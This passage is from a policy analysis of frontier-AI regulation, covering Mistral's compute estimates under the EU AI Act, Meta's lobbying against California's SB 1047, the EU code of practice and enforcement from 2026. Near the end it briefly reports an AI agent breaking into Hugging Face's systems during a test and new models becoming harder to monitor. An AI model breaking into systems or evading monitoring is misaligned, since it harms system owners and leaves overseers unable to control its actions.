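With all the chips running at half their top speed, that would take about 78 days, and at 30% it would take 130. Both are possible, so the hardware alone doesn't show whether the model is above the threshold. Because the model has a permissive open-source licence, Apache 2.0, Mistral needs only a copyright policy and a training summary if the model is below the threshold, but must give the Commission everything on the list if it is above.

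The evidence is stronger for Mistral Large 4, which the company announced in October 2026. In *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, Mistral AI calls it its largest and most capable model to date, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, reported that Mistral trained it from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each of these can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds, so at half the top speed the total is:

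4,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × (5.2 × 10^6) × 0.5 = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is probably too high, because it would mean that Mistral used about 88 trillion tokens, more than twice the 36 trillion that the Chinese company Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. With 36 trillion tokens, Large 4 would have taken 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP to train, only just above the threshold. Training would have stayed below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than about 19% of their top speed over the two months, which would be a poor result for a company proud of its engineering. Large 4 is therefore probably an upper-tier model, though possibly by a very small margin.

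Mistral also released the model much as a developer of an upper-tier model might. Franzen reported that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights. It had published them by 29 October, according to Euronews. In 2023 Mensch had defended releasing a model that would explain how to build a bomb, arguing that application makers should add the safeguards. The testing period may have served marketing as much as safety, but Mistral evidently found the delay manageable.

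It is harder to establish whether Mistral has notified the Commission of any model. In its legal documentation, *Mistral Large 3.0* classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", and *Mistral Medium 3.0* gives the same label to three versions of the smaller Medium model, including one from April 2026. Neither page mentions systemic risk. That suggests Mistral places these models in the lower tier, although the label also applies to models in the upper tier. The Large 3 page records no notification, but the Act doesn't require developers to announce one. Instead, the Commission is responsible for publishing a list of systemic-risk models.

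If Mistral does have to notify the Commission about Large 4, it could still argue that the model is an exception. The tier is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and Mistral compares Large 4's overall performance mainly with other open models. Many developers will soon be able to make a similar argument. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to this.

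Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold without a new law. On these estimates, raising it to 10^26 FLOP, the level in California's SB 1047, would remove every Mistral model and the largest Llama 3.1 from the upper tier. Of the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 would remain.

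## California's SB 1047 and Meta's opposition, 2024

On 7 February 2024, before the European Parliament had approved the final AI Act, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, where Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The bill dealt only with models larger than any then on the market and the disasters they might cause, such as a biological attack or the shutdown of an electric grid. It left out copyright, energy use and hiring tools. Meta opposed the bill in public, whereas it had lobbied against parts of the EU's law mainly in documents it sent to governments.

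### Covered models and critical harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. If Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their top speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at a hypothetical $2.50 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.80 an hour, a model could pass the compute threshold without being covered. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million threshold.

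A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Using that many operations to fine-tune a model with 405 billion parameters would take about 12 trillion tokens of text. A start-up that fine-tuned the same model on 100 million tokens would use about 1/120,000 as many operations.

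The bill applied to "critical harms", which it defined as:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

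SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled".

### What the developer had to do

Before training began, a developer had to have protections in place against theft of the model, including by sophisticated attackers, and a way to shut it down. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harms, when it would shut the model down, and which senior staff were responsible. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

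Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it routinely inside the company. After release, it had to hire an outside auditor and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

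The bill would have required companies with very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also called for creating CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

Under SB 1047, employees could report dangers to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and their employer could not stop or punish them. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and it applied to warnings about models below the thresholds. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote lengthy letters about the bill but said little about these provisions.

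The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the model's computing cost, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $150 million to train, the maximum fines would be $15 million and then $45 million, which Meta could easily have paid. But the attorney general could also seek damages and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. A developer could not use a contract or licence to pass the liability on to its users. After a disaster that cost $500 million or more, the damages would have mattered far more to Meta than the fine.

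### Llama 3.1 405B and the thresholds

In July 2024, Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. It had trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training computation gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models but only 38% of California's. Under the same assumptions about chips and prices, the computing would have cost about $53 million, so the model also falls short of the cost condition. SB 1047 would not have covered any model Meta had released.

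The investment firm a16z, which had led Mistral's funding round in December 2023, overstated how close existing models were to being covered by the bill. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) listed Llama 3.1 405B among three models that already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25. But that threshold applied only to further training of a model that was already covered, and the threshold for a new model like Llama was 10^26.

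Meta did have reason to consider how the bill would affect its next model. The same letter cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^26 FLOP after about eight months. Meta's training computation actually grew more slowly, and Epoch AI's estimates from mid-2025 include no Meta model above that level. But Meta couldn't have been sure of this when it was deciding in 2024 whether to fight the bill.

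### The August amendments

Wiener had already narrowed the bill several times before the summer. Wiener (2024) said in a July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that he had added the $100 million condition to avoid accidentally covering start-ups. He made the largest changes on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

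The table compares the bill in June with the final version. The June column is based on an official analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, explained most of the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presenting them as concessions to industry, academics and open-source developers.

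| Subject | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for safety measures | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Yearly report on compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no new criminal liability |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division, board of five | Existing state agency, board of nine |
| Specific tests | Named before training | Recorded before release |
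| Outside audit | Certificate required before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the division | Published with redactions |
| Fines | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million |
| Prices | Uniform public price list for access to a model | Dropped |

Most of these changes helped developers, but audits would have started earlier and the public would have seen more of the paperwork. The price list was an odd provision for a safety bill. It would have made models easier to compare on price, which pushes a market towards commoditization. Calvin wrote that both start-ups and larger companies had complained about the provision.

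Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and asked him in particular to remove the Frontier Model Division. TechRepublic credited the amendments to Anthropic in its headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

### Rob Sherman's letter

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a vice president and deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, sent Wiener a five-page letter. Meta had never before publicly attacked AI regulation at the state level, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that Meta shared the aim of developing the most capable models safely. The European Audiovisual Observatory quoted his four main objections: the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that small businesses rely on, depend on standards that did not exist, and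 fragment regulation.

His complaint about standards was largely correct in June. Before training a model, developers would have had to name tests sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the model and its altered copies posed no unreasonable risk, but no one had agreed on such tests. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, had asked legislators in May to let NIST, the federal standards agency, finish its work first. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, repeated the objection in an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats.

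In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) pointed out that NIST had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of such models. The largest developers had also promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, to do similar testing. He argued that lawmakers would never pass a law if they waited until standards were completely clear. Meta had made these promises too, so it could hardly argue that nobody knew how to begin testing.

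The amendments addressed part of Sherman's objection. The amended bill required developers to take reasonable care and to consider NIST's guidance and the industry's best practices. But a developer might have learned only in court whether it had taken enough care. The court would have considered, among other factors, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers with comparable models. It could therefore have compared Meta with companies that keep their weights on their own servers and can correct a mistake after release.

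Sherman also called the duties on open-source providers "unrealistic", and the legislature's analysts partly agreed. The June text made the original developer responsible for altered copies of its model unless whoever altered them had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold was high enough to protect start-ups, but it left a company like Meta responsible for almost all the changes other people made to its model. OpenAI says that further training on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, begins to change a model's behaviour. The privacy committee's analysis cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every copy altered with less computing than the threshold.

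After the amendments, Meta would have been liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had materially enabled the harm. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch, in which case the original developer would not be responsible. The new definition of an altered copy seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it included copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the bill did not cover a copy fine-tuned for $1,000, although such cheap copies were the ones that had worried the analysts.

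The developer would still have had to explain how its tests dealt with later changes to the model, including the removal of safeguards. This is feasible, because a developer can train its own copy to stop refusing harmful requests and then test what the copy can do. But if the copy is dangerous, a developer of open weights can do little except keep the weights private. Wiener replied to Sherman on the day of the letter that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". That was true in general, but the bill would in effect have banned open sourcing a sufficiently dangerous model, as its supporters intended.

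Several opponents also claimed that the bill required a "kill switch" in models that others had downloaded. Wiener replied that a developer only had to be able to shut down models in its possession. a16z pointed out that the text applied the limit "controlled by a developer" only to copies of a covered model, not to the covered model itself. The objection was weak because the bill counted every downloaded model as a copy, but the final version extended the limit to the covered model anyway.

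Sherman's third main point was that the bill would deter innovation and discourage a key way for small businesses to compete. Wiener replied that it didn't cover start-ups, but this didn't address their reliance on other companies' models. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, many start-ups use open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. If Meta stopped releasing its largest models, those start-ups would lose a free source of models even though the bill didn't apply to them.

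This is a better argument than a16z's claim that the bill covered start-ups directly. The firm noted that many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million. But start-ups have to spend that money on salaries and several models, while the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the bill's definition of a developer contradicts this.

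Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese anyway, though Stoica may have been right that the bill would have sped this up.

Other opponents predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. He added that people had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law. a16z answered that the bill never mentioned doing business in California. The final text doesn't mention it either, so whether the law covered companies that left would have depended on how courts read it.

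Government Technology reported another passage of the letter, in which Meta complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who could be held responsible for how others used their technology. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had made a similar argument in Europe. Calvin replied that a company that imposes such a severe risk on the public without good reason should take responsibility for the consequences.

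In July, while the bill was before the Assembly, Zuckerberg published his letter in favour of open-source AI. He argued that open models would spread the technology more evenly and safely, which supports Sherman's claim that discouraging them would make AI less safe. Time called the letter a deft political move.

### Other critics and supporters

OpenAI came out against the bill in August, arguing that the federal government should act instead. According to Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended in 2023 that governments license the most powerful models. SB 1047 was milder because it would not have required developers to get permission. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, The Markup reported.

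The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, and the trade association TechNet opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter against the bill that more than 130 founders signed. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports that Y Combinator's head of public policy said the letter had come together in less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech".

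That letter claimed that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. a16z made the argument more carefully, warning that executives who had to swear to uncertain predictions would let their lawyers list every conceivable risk, making the certifications useless. Wiener dropped the perjury clause two weeks later.

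Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that work on open-source software and models, supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute but asked for major changes. They argued that the maker of a word processor can't give an assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", a term the August amendments later replaced.

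Lofgren complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation. Wiener sent her a list of other California bills on those problems. One, AB 2930, came much closer than SB 1047 to regulating a hiring tool, because it would have required the developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' effects. Wiener added that several technology companies opposed to SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on his list. He didn't name the companies, and he was defending his own bill, but if he was right, they did not simply prefer rules on applications to rules on models.

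Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, supported the bill. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, opposed it. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, posted on 26 August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill.

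### Did expecting cheap models predict opposition?

Companies' positions on SB 1047 only partly fit the idea that commoditization explains the lobbying. If it did, we would expect opposition from companies that thought models would become cheap and interchangeable, and less opposition, or even support, from those that thought they would stay ahead.

| Company or investor | Interest in the price of models | Position on SB 1047 |
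|---|---|---|
| Meta | Gains when models are cheap | Opposed |
| Y Combinator | Funds start-ups, many of which use others' models | Opposed |
| a16z | Funds open-source developers and other AI start-ups | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Sells access to leading closed models | Opposed |
| Google | Sells access to leading closed models and uses them in its own products | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Sells access to leading closed models | Cautious support after amendments |
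| xAI | Sold access to models that were behind the leaders in 2024 | Musk in favour |

OpenAI and Google are the main counterexamples to this explanation. Both could afford the tests, had promised to do most of them anyway, and would have gained if Meta had stopped giving away a competing product, yet they opposed the bill. The simpler assumption that companies dislike binding rules on their own products fits Meta, OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic or Musk. Both had warned publicly for years about catastrophic risks from AI, which probably explains their position better than any forecast of prices.

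Companies that build on other people's models could reasonably support or oppose SB 1047, since they want models that are both cheap and safe. Simon Last and Paul Lekas of SIIA took opposite sides in a pair of opinion articles. Last, who co-founded Notion, a maker of note and document software with built-in AI, supported the bill. He argued that testing the underlying models would reduce risks for the whole industry without burdening small companies. Europe's small technology companies had made the same case for model-level rules in 2023. Lekas replied that nobody can anticipate every misuse, and compared the bill to taking a medicine off the market because someone had overdosed.

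a16z came closest to the argument about fixed costs. Large software companies have "armies of lawyers", it wrote, while start-ups spend most of their money on computing and would have to pay expensive outside counsel. Such a cost would push small developers out and leave the market to large ones, as in the worked example with unequal developers. But the firm said nothing about thin margins on models. By April 2026 its view of the market was more explicit. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, wrote for the firm that competition was moving from the best model to the best platform for building models, and that cheap, easily modified open-source tools were likely to become the foundation. Jai Ramaswamy had also signed the 2024 letter to Wiener, so he may have expected this two years earlier, but the letter doesn't say so.

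Liability explains Meta's opposition at least as well as commoditization does. The thresholds exempted Meta's existing models, and it could easily pay for tests on the next one. But the bill could have made Meta pay for a disaster involving a copy it no longer controlled, and Sherman complained about responsibility for other people's uses of a model. Meta stayed opposed after the August amendments, which limited this liability without removing it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that the technology companies were really worried about liability. Gandhi was campaigning against the companies, but their letters support his claim.

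### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. (Some reports from the night of the Assembly vote give different totals, such as 41 to 9 in Ghaffary (2024).) Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though the final bill was milder in most respects. The companies' campaign and the objections of Lofgren and other Democrats in Congress are both likely reasons.

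The opponents then turned to Governor Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to him that the bill could hinder the use of open-source models and hurt small businesses. The Democrats on the House science committee had also written to him about the lack of technical standards, according to their later letter to the Assembly's speaker.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were, so it would have missed small models in high-risk settings and put strict rules on large models doing harmless work. He was right about the small models, since the bill would have done nothing about a biased hiring tool built on one. But the bill was aimed at weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which rules on applications can easily miss.

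In a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that he had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to change it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* said the veto echoed Silicon Valley's concerns, and reported that AI programmers who shared a house held a party to celebrate.

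The campaign's effect on the bill's text is easier to show than its effect on the veto. Within a month of a16z's letter, Wiener had addressed three of the firm's complaints by dropping the perjury clause, correcting the wording on shutdowns and exempting safety protocols from public-records requests. Anthropic had asked for the Frontier Model Division to be removed, and it was.

Newsom's stated reason resembles the general argument for regulating applications, which a16z and Andrew Ng had used against the bill. But he was already wary in May 2024, before most of the campaign and a month before Sherman's letter, when he told an AI symposium that California would put itself in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated. The summary of Newsom's reasons does not include Sherman's main complaints, which were about missing standards and open-source developers. The companies may have confirmed a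 decision that Newsom was already inclined to make, and a veto would have been politically harder if OpenAI, Google and Meta had all supported the bill.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose workable rules for the most advanced models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The next year, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

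## Applying the EU rules, 2025 to 2026

In September 2024, thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began work on a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act doesn't list the tests that developers of systemic-risk models must run or define an acceptable result, so the experts had to supply that detail. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties, but the final Act binds developers whether or not they follow the code.

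The experts wrote three drafts, missed a deadline in May 2025 and delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter describes practical ways to carry out the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with models in the upper tier.

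Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove their compliance in other ways. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A company that means to comply anyway therefore has a good reason to sign unless the code requires more than the Act does, and much of the lobbying was about whether it did.

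### Access to the drafters

More than 1,000 organizations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, admitted nearly 400 organizations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, found that they did not take part on equal terms. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies, including Meta, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, which also included Mistral.

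The other 350 or so organizations attended plenaries and working groups. They had to submit questions beforehand through an app, where participants voted for the ones they liked, and they could speak only if they had booked a slot. Participants said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

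Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. They did in number of organizations, but not in time spent with the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Separate meetings with developers are also easy to justify, because only the developers know how they test their models, but withholding the minutes is harder to defend.

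The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024, while working on the code. Another, the think tank CEPS, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarized written comments, which gave them some influence over what the experts read but none over the final wording.

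### How the drafts changed

The clearest changes came between the second draft, of December 2024, and the third, of March 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
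| Copyright-infringing use of the model | Prohibited | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

The third draft required a developer to examine the risk of discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the abilities that put the model in the upper tier. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change, in identical words. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organization, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

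This repeated the argument for regulating applications, but within a rule about models. The argument has some merit, since small models can have the same bias as large ones. But it means that every company building on a very large model has a separate duty to look for the bias in it. The final code names four risks that signatories with upper-tier models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

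*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the Bundestag's register, had asked for "reasonable efforts" as the copyright standard for opt-outs and for checking datasets. The third draft used the phrase for datasets, but it is a common legal phrase, so the match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Still, the experts moved towards what the companies wanted on each point in the table, and the final code left out the duty to check other people's datasets.

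The experts had a practical reason to give way, because a voluntary code is nearly useless if the largest developers refuse to sign it. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist had said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's monitoring of the Act, accepted the final code, calling it a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

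### Mistral asks for a pause and signs

In early July 2025, before the code was published, executives of European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative published their letter, which had 46 signatories at first, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission's AI Code of Practice, Citing 'Overreach'*. Mensch signed for Mistral. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who had helped initiate the June 2023 letter against the Parliament's draft, signed for the initiative. Airbus and Carrefour were again among the companies. Neither Meta nor Aleph Alpha appears on the list.

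The signatories wanted to postpone both the duties on general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those on high-risk systems, due in August 2026. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and pointed out that the guidelines, standards and code that companies needed in order to comply did not exist yet. They did not argue that the EU should regulate uses instead of models.

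The Commission refused within days. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 4 July, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported. By 18 July Mistral had signed the code, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

Mistral's request for a delay was consistent with its decision to sign the code. Asking had almost no downside for the company. Once the Commission had refused, the duties were certain to apply from 2 August, and signing was the easiest way to show compliance. The publication of the code had also resolved one of the letter's complaints. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, also asked for a delay and then signed.

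The letter is harder to reconcile with Mensch's position in 2023. He preferred application-level rules then, but when the main ones were a year away, he asked the Commission to postpone them too. A company that simply dislikes regulation would have done the same. But the missing standards were a real problem, and a sincere supporter of application-level rules could have wanted to wait for the standards.

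### Meta refuses

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign the code of practice. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a statement quoted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that this overreach would "throttle" the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. He cited the pause letter, which Mistral had signed, as support.

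The code's text contradicts the objection about scope. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the text describes the code as guidance for meeting existing duties "without creating new ones". Kaplan could reply that a detailed commitment binds a company more tightly than the general duty behind it. For example, the Act requires an adequate risk assessment but leaves a developer some freedom to decide what is adequate, and a signatory gives up part of that freedom. That is a fair reason not to sign, but Meta still has the duty, and Kaplan identifies no particular measure that went too far in his quoted remarks.

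Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is odd, because the Commission offers signatories more certainty than non-signatories. It makes more sense if Meta expected trouble over the copyright chapter. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Meta had used LibGen, a collection of 7.5 million pirated books, to train Llama 3, and people who followed the drafting said that the industry fought harder over copyright than over anything else. However, Kaplan did not mention copyright. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so Meta could also have left out the chapter it disliked, but it rejected the whole code.

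OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all signed, although they had lobbied for years against parts of the same law. They also had the money to comply in their own way, so Meta's size doesn't explain its refusal. The experts had softened several of the duties that companies complained about, but this doesn't seem to have swayed Meta, which made the same charge against the final version as against the second draft.

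### Aleph Alpha changes sides

Aleph Alpha signed the code of practice in time for the first list of 26 signatories on 1 August. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that the company would accept the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk. The Commission listed the company without noting this exception. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to build upper-tier models.

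Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* says the company helped shape the code at the AI Office's invitation. It adds that progress comes from engaging with rules rather than "resisting" them. In 2023 the company had told the German government to regulate only applications.

A change in Aleph Alpha's business explains its new support for model-level rules better than a change in its views does. It had opposed such rules when it expected to have to follow them. By 2025, according to Bertuzzi, it was selling AI products to other companies and adapting models that others had trained. As a customer of model developers, it now stood to receive information under the rules, and the duty it praised first was transparency towards companies that build on a model. It also liked the code's lighter obligations for small developers.

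### The Digital Omnibus

The request for a delay partly succeeded a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Parliament and the member states agreed on the part about AI in May 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The delay for hiring tools was sixteen months, eight fewer than the letter had asked for.

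The duties on general-purpose models did not change, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, as planned. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the Commission had also proposed to centralize the supervision of AI systems built on general-purpose models. That proposal would change who supervises the systems but not the developers' duties.

For now, the EU's rules are nearly the reverse of what Mistral and Aleph Alpha asked for in 2023. In the hiring example, the model's developer must already have its documentation and copyright policy, while the high-risk rules don't require the tool's builder to look for bias until December 2027.

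It is difficult to say how much the letter contributed. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the Omnibus with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and concluded that the companies had shaped it. But in the letter, Mensch and the other signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing the Act, so politicians were already considering a delay. The Commission had promised to simplify its rules in any case, and the late standards gave it a practical reason to start with the high-risk ones. Postponing the model duties would have been harder to justify after the code had appeared and most large developers had signed it.

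### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had 145 staff when its new powers began, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission wanted 38 more staff, depending on the 2027 budget. The official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

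On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported more than 30 recipients. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, wrote that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler described the earlier supervision as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that the office now expected companies to be ready. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A company building a hiring tool can presumably use that channel if the model's developer won't give it the information the Act requires.

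In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the model hub Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic also had incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

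All these steps are requests for information. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bertuzzi (2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*) that the Commission should not neglect fundamental rights by putting all its effort into cyberattacks and loss of control.

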